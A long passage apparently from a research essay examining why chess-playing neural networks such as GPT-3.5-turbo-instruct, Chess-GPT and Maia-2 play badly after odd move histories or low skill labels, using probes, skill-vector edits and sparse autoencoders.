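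In experiments on a smaller model, strange move histories led to more illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained a network with 86 million parameters to predict the next token in 16 million Lichess games. They then had it play Black against a program that moved at random. When the games began with ten moves from a real game, the network eventually made an illegal move in 10.7% of them. When the games began with random legal moves, it did so in 24% of games after 20 random moves, 36% after 40 and about 50% after 60.

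The random openings did less harm when sensible moves followed them. Balogh and Jelasity also ran games in which White played the network's own most probable legal move, and the network made an illegal move in 29% of those with a normal opening, 20% of those with 20 random moves and 35% of those with 60. These figures are for whole games, while a puzzle takes only a few moves. Confusion bad enough to cause illegal moves is therefore probably too rare to halve the success rate on puzzles, though a model can be wrong about where a piece is and still make a legal move.

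There is also some evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct copes with odd positions, since it rarely made an illegal move after the random openings in *Debunking the Chessboard*. Acher couldn't measure how well the model played in those games, because the random moves usually gave one side a large advantage.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compared a model's activations when different move orders led to the same position. They trained a 12-layer network on Lichess games and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the last layer, the average similarity between two routes to the same position was about 0.7 higher than between unrelated games, so the network represents the different routes in largely the same way. But the routes came from ordinary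 games, which are much easier to follow than Carlini's, and with a similarity below 1, the activations could also encode other information, such as an estimate of the players' strength.

The training data gives a reason to doubt the skill explanation for this model. If OpenAI filtered the model's chess games by rating, as it did GPT-4's, the model could hardly have learned in detail how beginners move.

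The simplest test that could separate the two explanations is to count illegal moves and wrong moves separately, since Carlini's pass mark doesn't distinguish them. If illegal moves become more frequent, the model is losing track of the position. A confused model's wrong moves should be ones that would be good if a piece stood on another square, such as defending against an attack that doesn't exist. An imitator of weak players should instead make the mistakes that weak players make in that position.

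One could also write histories full of ordinary beginners' mistakes, which are easy to follow but clearly weak. If the model was trained on enough such games, confusion should have little effect, so a large drop in its success rate would point to skill inference.

With an open model, researchers could train a linear probe to read the position from its activations after an absurd history. If the probe places every piece correctly and the model still plays badly, confusion about the position becomes a less likely explanation, though the model may not use the information that the probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity tried to provoke illegal moves by steering games toward positions where the probe made errors. When the network trained on Lichess games did make an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's version of the board too, so the probe's errors didn't explain it.

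A better test is to read the model's estimate of the players' strength and then change it. Karvonen did both with his own models, and his probe classified nearly all games with random openings as played by weak players. This favors the skill-inference explanation for those models, whose training data included many weaker players. Both explanations could be true of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but outsiders can't run this test on it.

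### An opponent that moves at random

A related question in an online discussion of language models and chess was whether a model that predicts game records should also start to play badly when its opponent moves at random, or should punish the bad moves.

One commenter argued that the model should play badly after foolish moves by one side, because they suggest a game between two foolish players. Another replied that this depends on the training data. The model should play at random if the records that contain a random player usually show two of them, but it should play well if they usually show a good program crushing a random player, especially when the prompt suggests strong play. The first commenter doubted that records of random play were common enough to matter. The second quickly found a game on Reddit in which a person had beaten a random program, but didn't find the many examples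 they had expected after a few more minutes of searching, and conceded that the first might be right.

The prediction depends on how closely the two players' strengths are correlated in the records. Lichess tends to pair people with similar ratings, so a blunder by White is some evidence that Black is weak too. But Black's own moves are much better evidence about Black. After the model has made a few good moves as Black, the game looks like one between a strong player and a very weak one, and the likely continuation is a quick win for Black.

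GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct won nearly all its legal games against Acher's random program. Those games lasted 14.4 moves on average, and the shortest ended on move two, when the random program allowed the fastest checkmate in chess. This shows that the model doesn't play as badly as its opponent, but not that it plays at full strength, because a weak club player would win these games too.

The result is compatible with Carlini's puzzle experiment. Against the random program, the model had made all of its side's moves, and most were good. Carlini's move histories contained absurd moves by both sides, including the side the model took over. A model that estimates each player's strength separately would beat the random program and do badly on the puzzles. The result also fits the explanation that the model gets confused, since the games against the random program were short and left fewer moves in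 which to lose track of the position.

### What the header does

If the model imitates the players that the text implies, the names and ratings in the header should affect its moves. Carlini had the impression that high ratings made little difference, but he did not compare the model's play with and without them. The model's measured rating was practically the same with each of Acher's two headers, but both headers described elite players and a win for White.

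His games offer a rough test of the result line's effect. The header listed White as the winner even when the model played Black. Across all games, the model's rating was 1715 as White and 1671 as Black, and much of the gap comes from games it forfeited by writing "1-0". In games with only legal moves, it did better as Black, at 1809 against 1725. This comparison favors Black because it leaves out the lost positions in which the model resigned. Even so, there is little sign that the model made worse moves because the header listed it as the loser.

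Experiments with the chat model GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that the moves matter more than the header. The model did better when continuing strong players' games, even though its prompts had no header, so any information about the players' strength had to come from the moves. The same study used a header for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but that header always named elite players and gave the win to the model's side.

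The invented example implies that the header should have only a weak effect for most of a game. Before the first move, the header is the only evidence of the players' strength. After 20 moves by each side, the moves provide far more evidence, and a header that contradicts them should lose most of its influence. A proper test would therefore give the model the same positions with ratings of 900 and 2900, both early and late in the game, and would also vary the result, but Carlini and Acher did neither.

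Later researchers built models in which such labels clearly matter, because training gave the labels a consistent meaning. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model that receives both players' ratings before the first move. Allie represents a rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a player rated 500 and one for a player rated 3000. A rating of 1500, for example, is 60% the weak list and 40% the strong one. This lets users choose the level at which Allie plays.

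*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) is the most direct test of text prompts. Badanin first trained a network on the moves alone from 1.07 billion Lichess games, then on games paired with descriptions of how one side had played. A final round taught it to favor moves that went with the right description over moves that went with a wrong one. When told to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, the model castled queenside in 94% of its games against Stockfish, up from 13%.

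Badanin also told it to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material. A model that follows this literally gives up pieces without a plan and loses to an accurate engine, so he treats a large drop in rating as a sign that the model obeyed. He adds that a model that was just playing badly could show the same drop. The castling result is easier to interpret. It shows that a few words can change the moves of a network trained to imitate people, but this network had millions of examples linking descriptions to moves. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had at most whatever headers were in its training data, and OpenAI hasn't said whether its chess games included them.

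## Chess-GPT: finding and changing the model's estimate of player skill

Karvonen trained chess models and looked inside them for an estimate of the players' strength. His work built on experiments with a simpler game, Othello, in which a network learned to track the board although its training did not reward good play.

### Othello-GPT: tracking a game without trying to win it

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer GPT network, to predict the next move from the earlier moves. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of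 random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games between strong human players.

The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its most probable one only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the random-game version. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

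They then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes misread at least 20% of the squares, but slightly more complex probes misread only 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes failed. Li's probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc's label changes after every move. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

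The network also uses this information. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a vector to the activations, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

So Othello-GPT tracks the board and bases its moves on it, but nothing in its training favors winning. If four moves are legal and only one avoids disaster, the best prediction for a random game gives each a 25% probability. A more accurate picture of the board would help the network identify the legal moves, but wouldn't make it prefer the good one.

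Li and colleagues also measured how much each square affected the predicted move. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In the version trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned some strategy. Yet probes read the board less accurately from this version than from the one trained on random games, and even the best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong.

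A probe can succeed by picking up an accidental correlation, so in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) instead trained seven language models of various designs on Othello and compared their activations. The models had learned very similar representations of the board, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was an artifact of the probes.

### Training Chess-GPT

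Othello-GPT's weaker results on human games suggested that a network might need to learn from huge numbers of random games to track a game well. Karvonen suspected that the human collection was too small. He could test this with chess because Lichess has billions of games. He used 16 million of them, about 120 times as many as in the Othello collection.

Karvonen trained two networks, known as Chess-GPT, a smaller one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and a larger one with 16 layers and 50 million. The training text contained only the moves, one character per token. It had no headers listing the players' ratings, so the networks could learn about playing strength only from the moves. Training covered about 60 billion characters, or roughly nine passes through the games. The larger network took 38 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards.

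The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. Against Stockfish level 0, which Karvonen rated at about 1300, the larger network scored 64% and the smaller one 46%. By the Elo formula, this puts the larger network at about 1400. Each of 100 sampled games it played had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying games from memory.

Karvonen also trained a network on games in which Stockfish, at a strength of about 3200, played White against opponents rated from 1300 to 3200. This network was only 100 to 200 points stronger than the one trained on human games, so a small network can evidently fall far short of the player it imitates.

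### Reading the board and erasing a piece

Karvonen trained linear probes on 10,000 games that the networks hadn't been trained on and tested them on another 10,000. Like Nanda and colleagues, he labelled pieces by whether they belonged to the side about to move. The best probe on the larger network classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network of the same shape. On a 64-square board, an error rate of 0.4% is about one wrong square in every four positions.

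The board recovered from the network's activations was most accurate at layer 6 in the smaller network and layer 12 in the larger one. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen inferred that the network computes many things in parallel instead of finishing the board first. If it finished the board first, the larger network might have worked out the position as early as the smaller one and used its extra layers to choose a move.

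To test whether the network uses this board, he erased pieces from it:

1. He let the network choose a move, such as advancing the pawn on c2.
2. He took the c2 pawn off a copy of the real board.
3. He subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the network's activations. The game record itself stayed the same, and nothing in it indicated that the pawn had gone.
4. He drew five new moves at temperature one and checked whether they were legal on the altered board.

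He repeated this in 5,000 positions. Without the edit, 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because it still moved the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%. The edited network also made more moves that were illegal on the original board, typically by moving another piece onto the missing piece's square. One would expect this if the network chooses its moves based on the board that the probe reads.

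The edits were imprecise. After Karvonen erased the c2 pawn, the probes also detected the other pawns less clearly. When he tried a range of strengths for each edit, he found one that gave legal moves about 98% of the time. That figure is an upper limit because he chose the strength by checking whether the moves were legal, but it suggests that imprecise editing caused most of the failures.

### An estimate of the players' skill

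Unlike the random Othello games, the Lichess games have good and bad players, and a network that can tell which is which will predict their moves better. Karvonen therefore looked for an estimate of skill in the network's activations. The training text left out the players' ratings, but he had them for every game and could use them to train a probe.

He first trained a probe to predict White's rating between turns 25 and 35, when the players have made enough moves to judge. Its average error was 150 points, but most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so always guessing a number in the middle would also give a small error. A probe on an untrained network was off by only 215 points. It is also very hard to tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player by a single game.

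Karvonen then left out the middle of the range and had the probe distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on the untrained one. This gap is a better measure of what training added, because guessing the average no longer helps. The untrained network still scored well above chance, perhaps because even a random network preserves some information about the text it receives. Karvonen had no explanation for why probes on the untrained networks became more accurate in deeper layers.

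A successful probe doesn't prove that the network represents skill itself. Karvonen acknowledged that the probe might be detecting something correlated with skill. For example, strong players choose different openings from weaker players, and their games may have more pieces left on turn 30.

The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, while the board probe peaked earlier. Karvonen therefore proposed that the network works out the position and a range of candidate moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that in the final layers this estimate affects which candidate it picks. Conditional imitation would need this order. However, by the last layer the network has also nearly settled on its next character, so the probe might be reading the quality of the move it is about to make. The apparent estimate of skill would then be a result of the choice rather than a cause.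 To find out, Karvonen had to change the estimate and see whether the moves changed.

### Making and adding the skill vector

Karvonen made a skill vector for each layer from 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, using the activations between turns 25 and 35. To strengthen the larger network, he added 0.1 times the vector in layers 11 to 15. To weaken it, he subtracted 0.1 times the vector in layers 1 to 15. He applied the change at every character of the record, and so throughout the game, but kept it small enough that over 98% of the network's moves were still legal. He also built a vector from the skill probe's weights, and this vector worked nearly as well in the larger network.

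The networks then played 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0 under each condition. Half the conditions started from the normal position, and the other half began with 20 random moves.

| Network and start | Score unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
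| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

(The larger network's unchanged score is higher than the earlier 64%, probably because Karvonen now limited the number of positions Stockfish searched per move instead of its thinking time.)

From the normal start, subtracting the vector lowered the larger network's rating by nearly 500 points, while adding it raised the rating by only about 20. After random moves, the larger network's score had fallen to 16.7%, and adding the vector multiplied it by 2.6. The network's weights were the same in all these games apart from this fixed addition, which contains no information about the position on the board. The network must therefore have been able to find better moves after a random start than it was making without the vector.

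### Did the network play badly because it predicted weak players?

Karvonen's explanation is that the network estimates that the players are weak and so predicts weak moves. Carlini suggested the same explanation for the puzzles with absurd move histories. To check it, Karvonen ran his skill probe on 4,000 games with random starts, and the probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. In his post on these experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he called the effect of the skill vector very strong evidence for this explanation.

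The probe's result is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The probe was trained only on ordinary games and had to assign one of two labels to every game, even one unlike any in its training data. The improved play is more convincing, because the added vector came from the difference between strong and weak players in real games, and adding it changed the network's play in the direction that Karvonen's explanation predicts.

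**Random positions may be unbalanced.** A reader of Karvonen's results suggested another reason for the collapse. Twenty random moves often leave one side far ahead, so luck might decide more of the games and pull every match towards 50%. A follow-up test had different levels of Stockfish play each other from the same kinds of start, with 5,000 games in each condition:

| Random moves at the start | Level 2's score against level 0 | Level 15's score against level 9 |
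|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| 40 | 77.9% | 67.5% |

The margin of error is about one percentage point. Twenty random moves didn't reduce the stronger side's score in either match, and in one they increased it. The stronger side always had White, which may have distorted the figures a little. But even without this test, luck alone couldn't explain Chess-GPT's drop from 69.6% to 16.7%, because it could only have brought the score down towards 50%.

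Some of the collapse could also come from Chess-GPT losing track of the pieces. The Stockfish games don't rule this out, because Stockfish receives the position directly, whereas Chess-GPT has to reconstruct it from the moves. Balogh and Jelasity found that a similar network made more illegal moves after random openings. Losing track of the pieces is a poor explanation for the part of the loss that the skill vector repaired, since the same vector is added in every position and can't specify where a particular piece stands. The vector could still improve board tracking indirectly if it moved the activations closer to those of ordinary games, where the network tracks the board better. Karvonen could have checked this by running his board probes on the random starts, with and without the vector, but he didn't report doing so.

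Random moves lowered the larger network's win rate by 52.9 percentage points, and the vector restored only about half of that, 26.5 points. If the whole drop came from the model estimating that the players were weak, a perfect correction should have restored nearly all of it. Karvonen couldn't tell whether the rest was due to unfamiliar positions or to a crude correction. Both seem likely to have contributed, but the results don't show how much each did.

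The skill vector helped only a little from the normal start, though it should have helped more if Chess-GPT was imitating average players while capable of playing like much better ones. The larger network gained 2.7 points, about three times the statistical error, but Karvonen reported the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate small gains. His explanation is that the network was already playing about as well as it could, because the average rating in its training data was 1690, above its own level. This comparison is rough because 1690 is a Lichess rating, while the network's rating came from games against Stockfish.

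Later work supports the idea of a ceiling. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten copies of Karvonen's larger network, each on the games of a different grandmaster, which is a more thorough way of changing whom a network imitates. Nine of the ten copies predicted their own grandmaster's moves better than the other copies did on average. Under stricter rules, in which a single illegal move lost the game, the original network scored 54.1% against Stockfish level 0, and the copies scored between 57.8% and 65.6%.

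These are modest gains for networks imitating players with an average rating of 2817. A score of 65.6% corresponds to a rating only about 110 points above Stockfish level 0. Illegal moves account for part of the shortfall, since blocking them raised the five best copies to between 76% and 79%, but that is still far below grandmaster strength. Fine-tuning also teaches a network new chess, so not all of the gain came from imitating a different player. From a normal start, a network of this size seems to be limited mainly by how much chess it can learn. After a random start it was playing below that limit, so the skill vector could restore much more.

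Subtracting the vector lowered Chess-GPT's scores, but almost any disturbance of a network's activations could make it play worse, and Karvonen didn't report a comparison with a random vector of the same size. In a different chess network, *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* found that moving the activations along a direction for pinned pieces changed the network's evaluations, but comparison with a placebo direction for a broader concept made the change harder to interpret. Chess-GPT's moves were still legal 98% of the time, which rules out gross damage but not subtler damage. The gain after random starts is better evidence, because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to make a network play much better.

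Win rates also don't show whether the weakened network makes the same mistakes as weak players. That comparison is easier with a network that takes player ratings as input. Maia-2, for example, receives each player's rating as one of 11 bands (*Playing Dumb*, 2026).

Even with these gaps, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chess-GPT pursues a win. The vector may have done more than raise the model's estimate of player skill, but in games that began with random moves, the model clearly wasn't using all the chess it had learned.

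### Better tools for reading and editing the network

Karvonen hoped that sparse autoencoders would allow more precise edits. A linear probe can find only what a researcher has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations into parts without labels:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x stands for the activations, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so only a few features describe any one position. Researchers look at the positions that activate each feature and try to work out what it represents.

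Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on the smaller Chess-GPT network and as many on Othello-GPT. Some features had a clear meaning. One was active when the player to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. The autoencoders learned these features without labels, so the features are further evidence that the network represents relations between pieces as well as their squares.

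However, the features were less accurate than probes at reading the whole board. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* gives them scores of 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello, where 1 means that they identify every piece correctly. But for Othello, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders gave a clearer picture than linear probes of how simple features combine, including whether a disc was safe from capture. The probes mainly found whatever was useful for classification.

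*Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, a study of these features by Kutasov and Steinberg, found that Chess-GPT relies on the notation more than the board probes alone would suggest. PGN marks a check with a plus sign, even though the position already shows that the king is under attack. The study examined 30 features that were active when the player to move was in check. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the plus sign from the record, these features almost never became active, and the share of the model's moves that were legal fell from about 100% to 60%.

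Yet the network could predict the plus sign about 97% of the time before it appeared. Without the sign, it still did better than it would have by ignoring the check. The project took five days, and Kutasov and Steinberg warned that it might contain bugs. If the result holds, Chess-GPT can detect a check from the position but often fails to use that information when the record lacks the plus sign.

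Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing for editing. Davis and colleagues compared them with linear probes in their own network, trained on 94 million games. They edited the network's activations to change its representation of what stood on a square, then measured how much probability it gave to moves that were legal on the new board. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, and edits based on sparse autoencoders 41%. With either method, edits that were too weak changed nothing, and edits at about ten times the best strength made the network produce nonsense.

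Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that the strength of an edit should shrink exponentially as the game record grows longer, or the network's output stops making sense. They edited the model's representation of the board, not its estimate of skill, so the rule may not carry over. Karvonen used the same edit strength from the first character of a game to the last. If skill edits follow the same rule, his setting was too weak early in the game or too strong later, and a better-adjusted vector might recover more of the playing strength that Chess-GPT lost after random moves.

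## Maia-2: weak play from a model that still holds stronger knowledge

Chess-GPT's training text contained no ratings, so Karvonen could change the model's estimate of the players' skill only by editing its activations. Other networks take a rating as part of their input, a design known as skill conditioning. A user can then keep the position fixed, change the player's rating from 1000 to 2000, and see how the predicted move changes. In the formula for conditional imitation, the user supplies the strength r, and the network only has to learn what players of that strength do.

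### What Maia-2 receives and predicts

Maia-2 takes board positions as input rather than game texts, so it isn't a language model. Each position is encoded as 18 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. Twelve grids show where each kind of piece stands, and the other six give the side to move, the castling rights and any en passant square. In the experiments with absurd and random move histories, the rival explanation was that the model had lost track of the pieces. Maia-2 can't do that because it gets the board directly. It also gets no earlier moves, so it can't infer the players' strength from them.

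Maia-2 receives two labels, one for the player to move and one for the opponent. Each label is one of 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The model is trained to predict the move the person actually played, including mistakes. It was trained on 9.15 billion positions from 169 million medium-speed games on Lichess. The training data excludes moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock, since rushed moves are a poor guide to skill.

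The ratings enter the network late. An encoder first turns the board into eight lists of numbers, without any information about the players. Two attention blocks then combine these lists. Each list has a query, which determines how much it takes from each of the others, and Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

query = query from the position + W × (player's rating vector, opponent's rating vector)

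Here W is a learned table of weights, and each rating vector is a learned list of 128 numbers for one band. An output layer, the same for all ratings, then turns the result into a probability for each move. The rating therefore changes how Maia-2 combines the features that the encoder extracts from the board, but not the features themselves.

In most positions, the rating makes no difference to the predicted move. *Maia-2* reports that changing the player's own rating alters the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating alters it in up to 6%. In one mate-in-one puzzle, the probability of the mating move rises from 0.22 to 0.45 as the rating rises from 1100 to 1900, and the mating move is the network's top choice from 1500 upwards.

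On a standard test set, Maia-2 predicted the human move in 53% of positions, compared with about 44% for Leela and 40% for Stockfish. No model can approach 100%, because even the same person doesn't always play the same move in the same position. Blunders are harder to predict than good moves, so a model that predicts a weak player "accurately" does so only in comparison with other models.

Maia-2 replaced the original Maia, a set of nine separate networks, each trained on players of one level. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each network plays somewhat better than the players it learned from because it averages out their individual mistakes. Because the networks were separate, their predictions were inconsistent across levels. In the puzzle above, for example, Maia 1100 found the mate but Maia 1700 missed it. The probability that the original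 Maia gave to the best move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2.

Researchers have studied the effects of changing the rating most closely in Maia-2, although it is no longer the best predictor of human moves. Its successor, Maia-3, reached 57.1% accuracy on a set of blitz positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Maia-3 also receives the previous seven positions, and *Chessformer* found that this history substantially improved its predictions.

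### Allie: how closely strength follows the rating

Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, also receives both players' ratings, but it is closer to Chess-GPT because it is a language model. It uses the GPT-2 design, has 355 million parameters, and was trained on 91 million blitz games. Each move is one token, and so is resigning. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned and in 0.1% of the others. This makes it more plausible that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's "1-0" was also a learned resignation.

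On the same blitz positions, Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted 53.7%, more than Maia-2 did, even though its header named two world champions and the games came from players of all levels. This result would fit a model that followed the level of play in the record more than the header. But a model that always imitated strong players would also match many of the moves that weaker players make, so the result doesn't prove it.

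To test whether Allie plays as well as its rating label indicates, its developers had it play people on Lichess and gave it each opponent's rating. A perfect system would score 50% against everybody. They grouped opponents by rating and calculated how strong Allie's results were against each group.

| Version of Allie | Average error in rating points | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
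|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Fixed amount of search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| More search where a person would think longer | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie was a fair match for opponents rated up to about 2100, but it scored only 11.1% against those above 2400. Choosing the most probable move helped a little, but with its rating set to 2500, this version performed at 2260 against 2500-rated players. Setting a higher rating evidently can't add skill that the network hasn't learned, just as the skill vector barely improved Chess-GPT's play from a normal start.

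The search versions look at possible continuations, about 50 per move on average, and judge them with Allie's own prediction of who will win. The result approximates the choice of move probabilities π that maximises

Σ Q(a) π(a) − λ D(π ‖ p)

where the sum runs over the moves a, Q(a) is the expected result after move a, p is Allie's prediction of the human move, and D measures how far π departs from p. The term with Q rewards winning, and the term with D penalises unhuman play. With a very large λ this would be pure imitation, and with λ at zero it would just pick the move with the best expected result. So by the working definition, Allie with search partly pursues a win.

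Search raised Allie's agreement with human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, but it raised Allie's performance against 2500-rated players by almost 400 points. A few moves per game can decide the result, so a high rate of agreement with human moves is weak evidence of whether a system is also trying to win. Search also made Allie nearly 100 points too strong for players rated 1100, who don't calculate as well as stronger players.

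### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

When Maia-2 blunders at a low rating, the network might no longer represent the facts that the better move depends on, such as a threat to one of its pieces. Or it might still represent the threat just as well but make a move that ignores it. *Playing Dumb*, a November 2026 paper by Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, tested these two hypotheses. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Maia-2.

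The researchers needed positions where the rating clearly makes a difference. They ran Maia-2 on a large collection of Lichess positions at all 11 ratings, always giving both players the same one, and kept the 2.28 million where the prediction switched once from a worse move to the best move as the rating rose. They then kept only those where the prediction for the lowest rating was a blunder, defined as a move that lowers winning probability by more than 10 percentage points. This left 1,147,280 positions.

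Next they defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check on the board. Most of them concern threats to a single square. One, for example, is whether the player to move attacks an opposing piece on e5 more times than the opponent defends it. Others cover forks, pins, the safety of the king and queen, and features such as open files. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated prediction dealt with at least one of these concepts that the low-rated prediction did not.

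The researchers then trained linear probes to detect each concept from the activations after each of the two attention blocks, with a separate probe for every concept, block and rating. They used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. It varied little with rating, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across the 11 ratings.

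The model might still have stored the same facts differently at each rating. To check this, the researchers trained probes at one rating and tested them at the others. Probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest, and probes trained at the lowest were between 94% and 95% accurate on activations from the highest. The model therefore represents the concepts in nearly the same form at every rating.

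These results are strong evidence that missing knowledge does not explain Maia-2's weak play, but the model's design made them likely. The encoder processes the position before the model uses any rating, and only two blocks follow. Those blocks would have had to erase the concepts for them to disappear at low ratings, and training does little to reward that.

However, the earlier probes in *Maia-2* recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position more accurately after the attention blocks when the network was given a higher rating. Probes for facts closer to the rules, such as whether the player can capture the enemy queen, showed no such trend. At a low rating, Maia-2 thus appears to represent the threats on the board just as well, but its activations contain a less accurate estimate of who stands better. Some of what strong play requires may therefore be weaker at low ratings.

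### Getting better moves out of the weak settings

Jiao and colleagues tested two ways of using this knowledge to get better moves from the network.

One experiment retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which has 8.2% of the model's parameters, to give the best move at every rating. The layer was retrained separately for each of the 71 concepts with at least 500 suitable positions, and each version was tested on positions not used in its training.

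The other experiment left all the weights unchanged. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the second attention block, found the features most closely associated with a concept, and multiplied their activity by a factor α between 2 and 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table gives the share of positions in which each version found the best move.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
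|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The new output layers removed most of the difference between the ratings. At the ratings where Maia-2 had originally chosen a worse move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%. Amplifying the concept features recovered less, though far more than amplifying random features did, and changed the probes' average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

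The retraining used the right answers, so the new layers might have learned to correct the low-rated activations. To check this, the researchers trained the layers again on activations from the highest rating only, where Maia-2 already found the best move. These layers still found the best move in 80.0% of positions in the lowest band.

The original output layer is also the same for all ratings, yet it does much worse there. This is probably because it was trained to reproduce weak players' mistakes and therefore has to respond to whatever in the activations encodes the rating. The new layers' training did not reward responding to the rating.

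### How far the recovery can be trusted

The size of the improvement depends partly on how the researchers chose the positions. They kept only those where Maia-2 finds the best move at the top rating and blunders at the bottom one, so its accuracy for players below 1100 had to be zero. The 14.4% figure is higher only because that band also includes ratings from 1100 to 1199. In an earlier sample, Maia-2 switched from a worse move to the best one in about 22% of positions, and about half of the switches in the new study started from a blunder. The results therefore apply to very roughly one position in ten, and they don't show how much unused knowledge Maia-2 has in the rest.

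The choice of positions also relied on Maia-2's predictions for weak players, not on the moves weak players made in those positions. Maia-2's general accuracy makes it plausible that many weak players would have blundered in the same way, but the study doesn't test this.

The retrained layers raise a more serious doubt. A layer trained for one concept didn't help with others, and from the second rating band upwards it did worse on their positions than the unchanged network. Jiao and colleagues see this as a sign that the layers draw on specific knowledge instead of improving play in general. That is reasonable, but the layers may also have learned shortcuts, because each was trained only on positions where the best move deals with its concept. If the concept is a weakly defended enemy piece on e5, the best move is usually to capture it, so a layer that favors captures on e5 will often be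 right. It would still need the activations to tell which piece can capture, but it would need much less chess knowledge than the accuracy of 82.8% implies.

One could test for shortcuts with positions where the threat exists but the obvious capture is a mistake. Another useful control would be positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating. If a retrained layer solved those just as often, it would be adding knowledge and not just using what the model already had.

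The experiment with features is less open to this objection, though it recovered only about 40% as much in the lowest band. Multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero, so the method mostly strengthens what the network has already detected in the position. The original output layer then turns the stronger signal into a better move. The researchers tuned the number of features and the value of α for each concept and rating, but they tested the settings on separate positions, and random features gained only about two points. The result of 42.7% against 16.3% is better evidence than the larger figure for the claim that Maia-2 has knowledge it isn't using.

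All 172 concepts are also static, meaning that a program can detect them from the current board, as it can a pin or a fork. None of them covers a combination that wins a piece three moves later, which requires working out the replies. The study doesn't show whether Maia-2 retains that kind of knowledge at low ratings, or whether it has much of it at any rating. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing planning over several moves next.

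### What weak play is evidence of

When Maia-2 overlooks a simple threat, it is often because it is predicting a player who would miss it, not because the network is weak. Even with a low skill label, its activations represent the threat, and with a higher label the same network finds the best move.

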